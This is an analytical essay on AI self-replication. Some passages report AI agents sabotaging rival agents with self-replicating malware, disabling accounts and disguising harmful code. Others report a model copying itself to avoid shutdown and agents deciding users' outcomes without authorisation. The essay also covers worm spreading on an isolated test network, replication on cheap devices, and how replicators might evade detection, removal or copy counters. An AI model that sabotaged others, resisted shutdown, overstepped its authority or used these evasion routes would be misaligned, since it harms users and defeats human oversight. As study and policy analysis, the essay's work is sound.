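Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, asked whether a small model could spread across unmonitored household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Anthropic published their study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, on 12 October. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) and 华尔街见闻's longer account in Chinese, *Claude团队又搞事*, describe four tests that are easy to confuse.

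| Test | Model | Result | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on cheap hardware | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Ran across 15 television boxes at 0.39 tokens a second | Split the model up and installed the pieces |
| Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Worked on 8 of 9 types | Chose the machines and the model to install |
| Spreading through a small network | GLM-5.2, much larger | Reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and seven in the fifth | Told it to spread and left the machines open |
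| Using notes from earlier attempts | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Success rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% | Passed the notes on |

The television boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model, so each box ran two of its layers. At 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, a 300-token command takes about 13 minutes to write, and a hundred take 21 hours. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that parts of the replication process could take days on low-powered hardware.

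The researchers also calculated that two million such television boxes, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Kimwolf, a real botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one controller), held more than two million devices at its peak, many of them television boxes. 华尔街见闻 reports that the copies would together produce 80,000 tokens a second, equal to about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, but the measured speed would give only about 52,000. Either figure is far below the output of a large data centre. The 15 boxes in the test also shared a local network. Few homes have 15 boxes, so in practice the pieces of a model would have to exchange data over the internet, probably more slowly.

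In the spreading test, the researchers built an isolated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, transfer itself and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did this on 39 of a possible 40 machines over the five trials. Smaller open models could do individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

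However, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rather than a copy of itself, as Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* reports in Romanian. The Llama model presumably couldn't have continued the process by itself, since newer small models failed. The result seems closest to the agent-file copying described earlier, because the worm couldn't solve problems on the next machine if someone cut off GLM-5.2.

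A self-contained replicator would need a single model small enough to run on the devices and able to manage the whole process. None of the four tests had such a model.

### Inherited notes

In the test with notes, an agent that failed to set up a model left a record of its errors and attempted fixes, which the researchers' software gave to a new agent. The researchers ran six generations of agents without changing the model's weights. They also let the small model get advice from Claude Opus 4.8, but this didn't help because the small model failed to produce useful questions.

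These are generations in a limited sense. Each agent was a new attempt at the same kind of task, and the researchers' software started it. No variants competed, so the improvement did not come from selection. The notes did carry inherited changes of the kind von Neumann had in mind, but these came from experience rather than from random errors.

A moderate gain in reliability can decide whether a lineage grows or dies out. Suppose each copy can try two new machines before someone wipes the device it runs on. At a 45% success rate, each copy leaves 0.9 successors on average, and 100 copies shrink to about 35 after ten generations. At 61%, each leaves 1.22, and 100 copies become about 730. At 84%, they become almost 18,000. The figure of two attempts is invented, and the success rates cover only setting up the model, which is one step of replication. But any lineage will shrink unless each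 copy leaves at least one successor on average.

### The forecast and its critics

Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2's performance on their simplified tests by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. They add that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after. Some news reports turned this into the stronger claim that small models would be able to replicate on their own by the end of the year. Financial Express, in *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*, reports that Anthropic said no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed in mid-October.

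They also expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days, the number would grow from 15 to two million in about seven weeks, assuming the replicator kept finding new devices just as easily and nobody cleaned up the old ones.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study technically interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He said that running a small model on cheap televisions doesn't amount to a security crisis. He seems right about the television test, in which people did all the installing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a month earlier that AI might hijack "the entire internet" within a year or sooner,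 but a network with the computing power of 40 data-centre chips falls far short of that. Anthropic thinks such a network might break into data centres for more computing power, but its experiments didn't show this.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, criticised the spreading test because the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the researchers told the programs to spread, and the target machines required no login. The instruction to spread matters little if the worry is misuse, because a criminal could give the same one. But it means the test didn't examine whether an agent would spread on its own initiative.

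The open targets limit how far the result generalizes, though perhaps less than in Palisade's test. Few companies would leave a server without a login, but many cheap devices ship with weak security, and Kimwolf had already taken control of two million devices without help from a language model.

An AI worm would also have to compete with ordinary malware such as Kimwolf for the same insecure devices, a difficulty that the critics didn't raise. Ordinary malware is much smaller and often faster. In the competition model from the previous section, the worm could lose if both could use nearly all the same devices, so it would need some that its rivals can't use. Zhou and Freeman claim that it would have this advantage, because a language model can work out how an unfamiliar device operates, while ordinary malware relies on what its author prepared. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the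 University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by this ability to improvise.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the scenario worth considering after three months of revelations about rogue AI activity, but said that nobody yet knows how likely it is. Her view seems fair, because the forecast extends a trend in small models' test results, and finding and keeping real devices may be harder than the tests were.

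### Copying without an instruction

"Unprompted" copying can mean that an agent copies itself when nothing in its task calls for it, or that it does so because copying helps with an assigned task. The second seems more likely in ordinary use. For example, an agent told to answer every customer within a minute has a good reason to start a second copy when the queue grows, whether or not its owner wants that.

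AI systems can copy themselves without an explicit instruction. Pan and colleagues reported some cases of this, and Futurism mentions an older version of ChatGPT that, in a simulation, tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that it would be shut down. The Fudan scenario in which a model copied itself to avoid a shutdown is not an example, because the researchers had instructed it to do so. Policymakers need to know how often self-copying happens during everyday work, but these cases come from situations that researchers built to bring it out.

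Agents have also written programs that copy themselves when nobody asked for any, in an experiment that had nothing to do with replication.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict modelled on something the company had seen in real use. Researchers started three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to rewrite a program on a fourth machine in a different programming language. Only one version could end up in service. The agents didn't know about one another at first. The researchers watched each episode for up to four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model they tested.

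Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents used increasingly aggressive malware, including self-replicating programs, to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. They disabled their rivals' accounts, repeatedly killed their processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- force, in which one agent locked the others out;
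- passivity, in which all but one gave up;
- truce, in which all three agreed to a solution, for example by standing down and asking a person to decide;
- no settlement within the time allowed.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the older models, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, one of the newest models, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

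The 98% figure is based on how the episodes ended. In some of them, a Mythos agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and making peace. Anthropic concluded that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated, and that they can take forceful action sooner. On a real server, a half-hour lockout might already have lost somebody a day's work.

A truce between agents may also fail their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. This is much better than sabotage, and people settle disputes in similar ways, but nobody had authorised the agents to decide which user would get what they wanted.

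The conflict could explain how one agent takes over a machine, but no agent displaced the others by multiplying. The researchers started all three agents, and none of the agents started another. All three were the same model, so that model's share of the server was the same whichever agent won. An agent that wins by force takes everything at once, and a limit on copies would not have prevented this.

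The self-replicating malware is a partial exception, because the agents made programs that copied themselves but were not new agents. If a worm counts as a replicator in a shared network, as it did in the earlier test cases, an agent that never copies itself can still release replicators. A rule that applied only to agents that copy themselves would not cover this.

Copying could still make such conflicts worse. Three agents can form three pairs of rivals, while thirty can form 435. A truce also requires everyone to agree. If each agent independently agreed 99% of the time, three would reach a truce in 97% of cases and thirty in 74%. Copies of one agent wouldn't decide independently, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

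### The flooded queue

In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

These figures show that an agent can crowd a shared resource without copying itself. They don't measure how much work was lost to the crowding, because they come from a single run and Anthropic doesn't give the number of jobs the system could have accepted without the flood. If a system treats all requests alike, one agent making 30 requests a second has the same effect as 30 agents each making one. A cap on the number of copies wouldn't have prevented the flood, but a small charge for each request might have.

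The flooding agents mainly obstructed one another. In the competition model, that could leave room for other kinds, but it may not do so here. An agent of another kind that asked for a place once a minute would have sent one request for every 1,800 from a single flooding agent, and might have waited a very long time.

To test whether one kind of agent can displace another by multiplying, researchers would need at least two kinds of agent that depend on the same resource and are free to start and pay for copies of themselves. They would then have to track each kind's share of the population over many generations. Anthropic's two experiments include a shared resource but none of the other conditions, so they can't supply the growth rates that the replicator equation requires.

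They are some guide to how those rates might change as one kind of agent becomes more common. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together for 12 hours, and counted how many of their proposed changes ended up in the shared program. The fraction fell as the teams grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those models proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. If copies must do useful work to keep running, a kind of agent with this problem would gain less and less from each further copy.

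Newer models partly avoid the coordination problem. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but by working almost entirely on their own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high completion rate while also doing a lot of work on shared files. If this trend continues, poor coordination will do less to limit how far one kind of agent can usefully multiply.

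## Disabling replication by ban, prevention and removal

A society that doubts it can live with self-replicating agents may try to have none. It can ban people from building or running them, design agents that cannot copy themselves, or remove existing copies. If a woman tells her agent to copy itself overnight, a ban would make her order illegal. A preventive design would leave the agent unable to rent a server. Removal would mean that the cloud company shuts down the copy.

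A ban on replication affects only people who respect it or fear the penalty. Prevention works for everyone who uses the agent as its developer built it, but not for someone who rebuilds it. Removal can deal with a copy that nobody controls, but only after copying has begun.

### What the red-line statements forbid

In Beijing in March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading scientists, produced an early proposal for a ban. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opposed any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, the statement's 24 signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

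The word "able" makes this a rule about capability, so a system could breach it without ever making a copy. The words "and assistance" require more than permission. The owner in the overnight case approved the copy but was asleep while the agent made it, so the agent broke the rule unless lending her cloud account counts as assistance. The rule also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, which most definitions of self-replication leave out.

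The signatories didn't specify whose approval counts. A criminal who orders a worm to spread has explicitly approved the copying and has probably assisted it. A separate red line on cyberattacks might cover the worm, but only if it caused serious losses. The statement doesn't mention the owner of the machine receiving the copy, whose approval arguably matters most.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Self-replication appears only in the accompanying answers to common questions, which give a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate "without explicit human authorization" as an example of a possible red line. The organisers say the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line. Their example drops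 the requirement for human assistance, so it would allow the overnight copy itself, but not an agent that could make more copies unasked. Their account of progress up to mid-2026 lists six workshops and talks with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no agreement between governments.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) has stricter wording. AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", with no exception for approved copying, although the introduction refers to "unauthorized" self-replication. The contributors define a behavioural red line as something an AI system must not do even when a person asks for it, but they stress that they don't necessarily want every item on their list to become law.

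### Laws and company policies

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that need attention. Recitals explain a law but don't create duties by themselves, and this one doesn't forbid replication, even when it is unapproved. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more demanding, though a model that can copy itself could still meet its requirements. According to Georgetown's CSET, the code requires providers to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to keep adding safeguards until that risk is acceptable.

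American bills from September 2026 would impose outright bans, but not on replication. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That threshold probably wouldn't cover the small models in Anthropic's tests on household devices. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a 9-billion-parameter model would reach 10²⁵ only after about 185 trillion tokens. A pause on training also wouldn't stop an agent from copying its files, since copying involves no training.

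In early 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave self-replication without human help the highest risk level in their threat models. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic saw this ability as a warning sign because systems that can spread may be harder to control.

Live in the Future, a little-known website, claims that both companies relaxed their policies over the following year. By its account, Anthropic removed self-replication from the thresholds that trigger its strictest safeguards, and OpenAI reclassified it as a research topic. If so, both companies may still worry about it. A company might drop its separate threshold for replication because it expects another threshold, such as one for cyberattacks, to cover the same models. But outsiders would then find it harder to tell when the ability to replicate should by itself delay a release.

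Crossing a company's threshold triggers safeguards rather than a ban, though the safeguards can be drastic. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for halting further development of models with critical cyberattack abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But companies can change the thresholds they set.

### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban can argue that the harm from replicators may be irreversible, that acting early takes little effort, that compliance with a clear rule is easier to check than an agent's conduct, and that a ban would sacrifice little of value.

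*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that society has to prevent existential catastrophes in advance because it can't learn from one afterwards. It also notes that people disagree about how much attention such risks deserve compared with present harms. A population of replicators, like ordinary malware today, may be impossible to remove even though people can recover from each harm it causes, such as stolen money, wasted computing time or spam.

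Expert estimates for AI-enabled worms suggest damage that is large but recoverable. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, the median estimate of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, when experts assumed the capability was widely available. The sample was small and the estimates very uncertain. Irreversible harm would require replicators to do something worse, for example because they run on models capable of seizing power or because long selection has changed how they behave. Neither seems impossible, but replication alone does not imply them.

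The argument for acting early is stronger. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser of the Global Call, fears that a few organisations could cross dangerous thresholds before legal limits exist, and that later remedies may come too late, according to Fast Company (2025). The campaign wants developers to prove in advance that their systems won't cross those thresholds. Few businesses depend on replicators today, so there is little opposition to a ban. However, it is already late to ban the capability itself, because some models small enough to run on a personal computer can replicate, and nobody can recall an open model from everyone who has downloaded it. A ban on using the capability could still come early.

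Letting some early replicators operate might make later ones easier to contain, but this seems a weak reason to tolerate fraud. The first replicators will probably be clumsy and may fund themselves through petty scams, using up easy money that a more capable successor could have taken and giving defenders some practice. If a ban keeps them all out, the first replicator to get through may find more free resources and less experienced defenders. However, defenders can practise on closed networks and close off the easy money themselves.

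A bright-line rule is also less clear than it looks. An inspector can count copies without judging whether each one is useful or honest, but can't tell from the count who decided to make them. In the overnight case, the cloud company's records would show that the woman's account rented a server. The records might look the same if she had rented it herself, or if the agent had rented it unasked.

The World Economic Forum contributors propose that a good red line should be clear and universal, and should cover behaviour that is obviously unacceptable. The overnight copy isn't obviously unacceptable. An exception for approved copying would solve that problem but make the ban harder to check, because the inspector would need a record of the approval and would have to decide whether a standing instruction such as "do whatever keeps the service running" counts. A ban with this exception would also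 be close to a licence.

If a ban on self-replication still lets owners start or approve copies, they lose only the time it takes them to respond. An agent that faces a long queue at 3 a.m. may have to wait until someone wakes up. That delay is minor for most businesses, but it would be more serious for systems that people can't reach for days. Owners would lose more under a ban without this exception, and such a ban might also wrong an emulated person if it covered her.

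The case seems strongest for a narrow rule that no agent may copy itself onto a machine without the machine owner's consent. Honest users would lose almost nothing, and laws against computer intrusion already cover much of this conduct. However, the rule would not restrict an agent that rents every server it uses and gradually displaces its rivals.

Any ban also needs enforcement. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body to verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Unlike a chemical stockpile, however, a population of replicators can grow back after inspectors reduce it, and agent files are much easier to hide than a chemical plant. Inspectors might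 be able to check large AI developers and data centres, but they would have little chance of finding every private copy.

### Agents that cannot copy themselves

A preventive design doesn't rely on users to obey a rule, but it is hard to build into a model. In the Fudan tests, replication took little more than copying files, running them and fixing errors, which are skills an agent also needs to maintain a website. A developer can train a model to refuse to copy itself, but the model keeps the ability, and if the model is open, someone else can train it to stop refusing.

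Limiting what the agent can reach is easier. An agent that can't read its own files, open accounts or spend money couldn't have made the overnight copy, however capable its model. But these limits apply only to the installation where they are set, and a user who gives the agent her cloud password removes some of them. She may have a good reason, since an agent that can rent a server is more useful.

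Developers also need a way to show that an agent can't replicate. Black and colleagues suggest using RepliBench, because a model that fails some of the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own. They don't claim that a model which passes every task can complete the whole process.

Evidence that an agent cannot do something can go out of date even if its model doesn't change. In Anthropic's test with inherited notes, a small model became much more reliable although its weights stayed the same. A developer who had judged it by its first attempts would have underestimated it. An assessment therefore has to cover the agent's tools and memory as well as its model, and someone has to repeat it as those change.

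### Removing copies that are already running

Suppose the overnight agent's copies have begun earning money and renting servers that their owner doesn't know about. The first difficulty is noticing them, because an agent that does nothing obviously harmful looks like any other web service that sends requests to a language model. Once someone notices the copies, there are four main points at which to intervene.

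| Intervention | Where it works | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Server hosts shut down its machines | The agent runs openly with an ordinary hosting company | It runs on hidden or hijacked machines, or across many owners' computers |
| Model providers refuse its requests | It needs a leading model that only a few companies offer | It switches provider or runs an open model |
| Payment companies cut off its money | It pays by card or through a bank | It uses cryptocurrency or free services |
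| Defenders exploit flaws in its software | Many copies run the same flawed program | Someone fixes the flaw, or the copies run different programs |

Model providers may have the most power over copies that consist of agent files, because a copy can't act without a model. This dependence was probably a stronger barrier in early 2026, when open models were worse at long tasks. By October, the open model GLM-5.2 could spread a worm through Anthropic's test network. Providers also have to distinguish a runaway agent from the many legitimate ones that use the same software.

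Software flaws are a less dependable way for defenders to disable replicators. OpenClaw has had many security flaws, but its developers fix them quickly to protect ordinary users. These fixes also protect any replicators that install the updates. Defenders who use a flaw to disable agents on other people's machines may themselves be breaking into those machines.

Combining the interventions helps, but perhaps less than it seems, because their failures would often coincide. If hosts, model providers and payment companies each caught 70% of copies independently, only 2.7% would escape all three. But a copy that runs an open model on a hijacked device doesn't need an ordinary host, a model provider or a bank account, so it could escape all three.

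Model providers cannot shut off copies that carry their own weights, but these copies are easier to notice. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, defenders could look for transfers of several gigabytes to newly infected devices, or for traffic between machines that don't normally communicate. A worm that spreads more slowly is harder to notice but gives defenders more time. Monitoring traffic this way won't find copies that consist only of agent files, which are too small to stand out.

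The malware Emotet shows how hard it can be to remove even an ordinary program. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its central servers and made arrests. The operation gave potential victims some relief, but within a year Emotet had re-emerged and was spreading again. Gupta (2026), in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*, notes that Anthropic's imagined device worm would have no central switch-off point.

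In another respect, a replicator might be easier to eliminate than Emotet. Criminals ran Emotet for money, so they had a reason to rebuild it. A replicator with no human backer can recover only from surviving copies, so defenders can eliminate it by removing every copy. But if its files are public, anyone who has kept them can start it again.

### Whether partial suppression backfires

Attempts to suppress replicators could leave the ones that resist removal to multiply, just as antibiotics can kill the susceptible bacteria in an infection and leave the resistant ones. On this view, the worst policy is to reduce the number of replicators without eliminating them all, so defenders should hold back any measure that isn't reasonably sure to clear a niche completely.

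Suppose, for example, that ten of 1,000 copies belong to a variant that hides well. Hiding slows its replication, so each of its copies leaves 1.1 successors per generation, compared with 1.2 for an ordinary copy. Without suppression, the variant's share of the population gradually falls. Defenders then start removing half of the ordinary copies in each generation, but they find and remove only 5% of the hidden ones. Ordinary copies now leave 0.6 successors each, and hidden ones leave 1.045.

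The campaign looks like a success only at first. After ten generations, the total has fallen by 98%, to about six ordinary copies and 16 hidden ones, but after 100 generations there are about 800 copies, all of them hidden.

Without the suppression campaign, the hidden variant in this example would have grown by 10% per generation instead of 4.5%, and there would have been far more ordinary copies, so the example doesn't show that the defenders should have done nothing. Suppression can increase the number of hidden copies if the two variants compete for the same limited resources, because removing ordinary copies then makes room for hidden ones. That may well happen with replicators that depend on the same insecure devices or the same scams. Even then, defenders have to weigh the later harm from the extra hidden copies against the harm they prevent now.

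Early removal is also much less likely to encounter resistant copies. If one copy in 1,000 hides well, a population of ten has a 1% chance of containing one, while a population of 1,000 has a 63% chance. The hidden variant may also die out by chance. If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.045, the line descending from a single hidden copy has a better than 90% chance of eventually dying out. Even with ten hidden copies, the chance that all their lines die out is about 40%.

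It seems sensible to attack a small, uniform population immediately, even with imperfect methods. For a large and varied population, defenders need a combination of measures that reduces every variant to fewer than one successor per copy, on average. If they can't do that, they should at least track which variants survive instead of relying on the total count.

### Hardening systems and preparing for replicators that stay

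Anthropic doubts that prevention and removal will be enough. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), it recommends making systems harder for replicators to spread through, but also says people should "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic's researchers expect many agents to run on all kinds of hardware, including some outside human control.

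Hardening reduces the number of machines that a replicator can use. If each copy in a lineage leaves an average of 1.22 successors and better security closes half of the openings, the average falls to 0.61 and the lineage shrinks. This works even if defenders find no copies. TechRadar lists practical measures such as automatic updates, longer support for old devices, and a ban on default passwords, which the UK already has.

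These measures would be worthwhile even if Anthropic's forecast is wrong, because ordinary malware exploits the same weaknesses. Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, which makes existing security work more relevant. But hardening won't quickly fix the millions of cheap devices already in homes, and it does nothing about an agent that rents its servers honestly instead of breaking into them.

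To contain replicators that persist, Anthropic's researchers suggest network quarantine, based on the response to the Mirai botnet. An infected household could reach only approved websites, and any other page would redirect to cleanup instructions. This is inconvenient for the household, which may not know that a device such as its television box is infected, but it gives the owner a reason to clean up the device.

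A society can prepare in this way and still forbid people to create or release replicators, just as countries outlaw malware while expecting to deal with more of it. It would have to keep paying for detection and cleanup even when few replicators remained, because a few surviving copies could multiply again.

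## Restricting the number, rate, range and inheritance of copies

A society that has to pay for detection and cleanup anyway could allow some replication and limit it. The woman with the overnight agent might let it copy itself, provided the copies stay on her cloud account, never number more than five, and all carry her name. Her cloud company could check that the copies stay on her account, but someone would have to count them, and checking whose name they carry would require a register of agents.

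### Range: keeping copies in one place

Freitas and Merkle would let molecular machines replicate only in an artificial, controlled environment such as a factory, which would ship simpler products that can't copy themselves. Jacobstein (2006) argues in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that such a factory doesn't need autonomous replicators. The document is a later version of guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft. He defines an autonomous replicator as a device that holds the machinery to build another like itself, the instructions for doing so, and the means of interpreting them. A specialised machine removed from the factory would lack some of these and could do nothing. The overnight agent also lacks one of them, because it relies on someone else's model.

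A host could confine software in a similar way by letting an agent copy itself within one data centre or one customer's account and blocking it from starting programs anywhere else. An agent that translates documents could then send out its translations but not copies of itself. But a host can't easily tell a translated document from a set of agent files, whereas a factory guard can tell a car from a machine tool. Confinement works much better for weights than for agent files because weights are much larger. If the host allows a gigabyte of outgoing data a day, a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days to leave, but 50 kilobytes of agent files could leave 20,000 times in one day.

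A restriction can also miss some replicators if it is defined by how they are made. Freitas and Merkle recount that after General Electric patented an engineered oil-eating microbe, American authorities prohibited the use of genetically engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories. This delayed cleanup work for a few years, until scientists developed better oil-eating bacteria without genetic engineering. In 1988 field tests, these bacteria removed oil contamination at about a fifth of the cost of earlier methods. The rule covered microbes made by genetic engineering, but not others that could also multiply in open soil. A rule that confined language-model agents but not ordinary computer worms would have a similar gap.

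### Dependence: needing something the copy can't make

A replicator that leaves its permitted area may still be harmless if it needs something it can get only inside that area. In the "broadcast architecture" that Freitas and Merkle describe, a central computer holds the plans and sends step-by-step instructions to many simple constructors. The constructors can build more constructors, but none of them stores the plans, so they all stop when the signal stops. A 1980 NASA study considered a replicating factory on the Moon that workers on Earth would control in this way. Dercuano's *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, a set of personal notes, adds that no robot in such a system holds the full construction program at once, so someone who captured one robot couldn't use it to restart the process elsewhere.

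Living cells have a similar arrangement. Ribosomes build proteins from messages that the nucleus sends, and a cell stops replicating if something blocks those messages. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment in which a blocking molecule cut the production of one protein by 98%. Whether the remaining 2% matters depends on how many copies each replicator would otherwise make. If blocking cuts output to 2%, a constructor that would have made ten copies in its lifetime makes 0.2 on average, and the population shrinks. One that would have made 100 still makes two, and the population grows.

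Biologists can also engineer a microbe to need a synthetic nutrient, although a few cells may mutate and survive without it. If one cell in 100 million could do so, a flask of a trillion cells would contain 10,000 of them. If the microbe needed two unrelated nutrients, each with the same failure rate, only one flask in 10,000 would contain a cell that could survive without both. This calculation assumes that no single mutation removes both needs. That assumption is less safe for an agent that can edit its own files, since it might delete several safeguards at once.

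Agent files depend on a model much as constructors depend on a signal, but this dependence does little to restrict copying when anyone can download an open model. Restricting agents that can use open models would require making them depend on something scarcer, such as a permission that hosts check before running a copy.

### Number: counting generations and copies

A generation counter is a number in an agent's files that rises by one with each generation. When it reaches a limit, the agent may not copy itself again. If every agent makes two copies and the limit is ten generations, the lineage ends with

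1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 agents,

counting the original. That takes 2,046 acts of copying. If each one loses the counter with probability p, the chance that at least one copy escapes the limit is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁴⁶

With p at 1 in 1,000, the chance that the counter fails somewhere in the lineage is about 87%. At 1 in a million, it is about 0.2%. One failure is enough to defeat the limit, because the escaped copy's descendants have no counter either. A society that allows more copying also needs a more reliable counter. With a limit of 20 generations instead of ten, the lineage reaches about 2.1 million agents, and even the one-in-a-million counter has an 88% chance of failing somewhere.

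Tampering may be a bigger problem than random errors. An agent that can edit its files can reset the counter, and agents that do so will leave more copies than those that don't. It seems much safer for the host to store the counter where the agent can't edit it.

A generation counter also limits only the depth of a lineage, so an agent could make a million copies of itself and use up just one generation. A society could instead give each lineage an allowance of, say, 100 copies, which parents divide among their children. The total then can't exceed 100, however the copies are spread across generations. A registry would have to hold the allowances, since an agent that held its own could duplicate it along with itself.

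Even a perfectly enforced cap on each lineage may not prevent one kind of agent from displacing others. If 1,000 people start agents from the same published files and each lineage stays within a cap of 100 copies, there could still be 100,000 copies of one kind. A cap on each kind's share would deal with this, but a regulator would then have to decide which agents are similar enough to count together, and developers would have good reason to make trivial changes so that their agents are counted separately.

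### Rate and cost: making copies slower or dearer

The simplest limit on rate is a minimum interval between copies. If each agent may copy itself once a day, one agent can become 1,024 in ten days. With a one-week interval, that takes ten weeks. In the competition model described earlier, slower copying doesn't change the final shares, but it gives other people more time to notice a problem and respond.

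The original Foresight guidelines suggest termination dates, after which a device stops working. A termination date reduces numbers only if copies expire before replacing themselves. A copy that lasts 30 days but needs 40 to replicate leaves no successors, while one that lasts just as long and replicates every ten days can still multiply.

A charge on copies reduces the profit from making them. In the example with contract lawyers, copying stopped at 5,000 lawyers, when pay fell to the $20,000 a year it cost to run a copy. An annual state charge of $5,000 per copy would stop copying at 4,000 lawyers, when pay reached $25,000. Clients would lose services they value at about $22 million, and the state would collect $20 million, so the net cost is small if one ignores the copies that were never made. The revenue would cover half of the displaced lawyers' $40 million loss.

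The charge wouldn't keep the lawyers in their jobs, though. If they can earn $60,000 elsewhere, the charge would have to reach $40,000 per copy for contract law to pay them as much, and clients would then get only about 1,667 lawyer-years. A modest charge on copies seems better at compensating people than at keeping them in their trade. Whoever collects the charge also has to know how many copies exist.

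An endowment rule requires a parent to give each copy some money of its own, which stays in the lineage. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form that would create a cost of this kind. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that people own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. An agent may copy itself, but the copy gets no assets unless the parent gives it some of the A-corp's, and the parent can no longer use what it gives away. The parent therefore has a reason to make fewer copies, and to make sure that a copy shares its goals before giving it any assets.

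Nothing in this arrangement stops a parent from making many copies with little money each. Suppose it has enough money for 500 million tokens of a language model's output. It could give all of this to one child, which would have plenty of time to find paying work but might lose everything to a single thief. Or it could make 100 children with enough for 5 million tokens each. If a thief uses a trick to empty one child's account and the trick doesn't work on the others, 99 carry on. Today's agents are not very good at holding on to money, so splitting the fund may be the better strategy for a lineage. If each child has an even chance of losing its money, independently of the others, a lineage with one child dies out half the time, while a lineage with 100 children keeps about 50 of them.

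If each child had to receive at least 100 million tokens, the parent would have enough for only five. The lineage would still have a 97% chance of surviving, but with two or three copies on average instead of 50.

The minimum endowment would also slow later generations. Suppose each copy earns enough surplus to buy a million tokens a day. If the minimum is 5 million tokens, each copy can endow a new one every five days, and one agent could become about a million in 100 days. If the minimum is 100 million, one agent could become only two in that time.

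A bank or registry would have to check that the same money isn't used to endow several copies. A child might pass its endowment on to a grandchild, or lend it back to the parent, which could then use it for the next child. The rule could prevent this by locking up the money for a period, or by requiring both parent and child to hold the minimum after each copying. A high minimum favours lineages that are already rich, but it gives victims something to claim. Arbel and colleagues want A-corps to have limited liability, so the owners would usually lose only what they had put in. Without a minimum, a copy with almost no assets could do damage that nobody pays for.

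### Inheritance: limiting what copies pass on

Even when the number of copies is limited, they may still change over time in ways that no one wants. The Foresight guidelines say that any information a replicator passes on should be free of errors, and that a device should encrypt its own blueprint. A copying error would then scramble the whole blueprint, so the faulty copy would fail to work instead of working differently.

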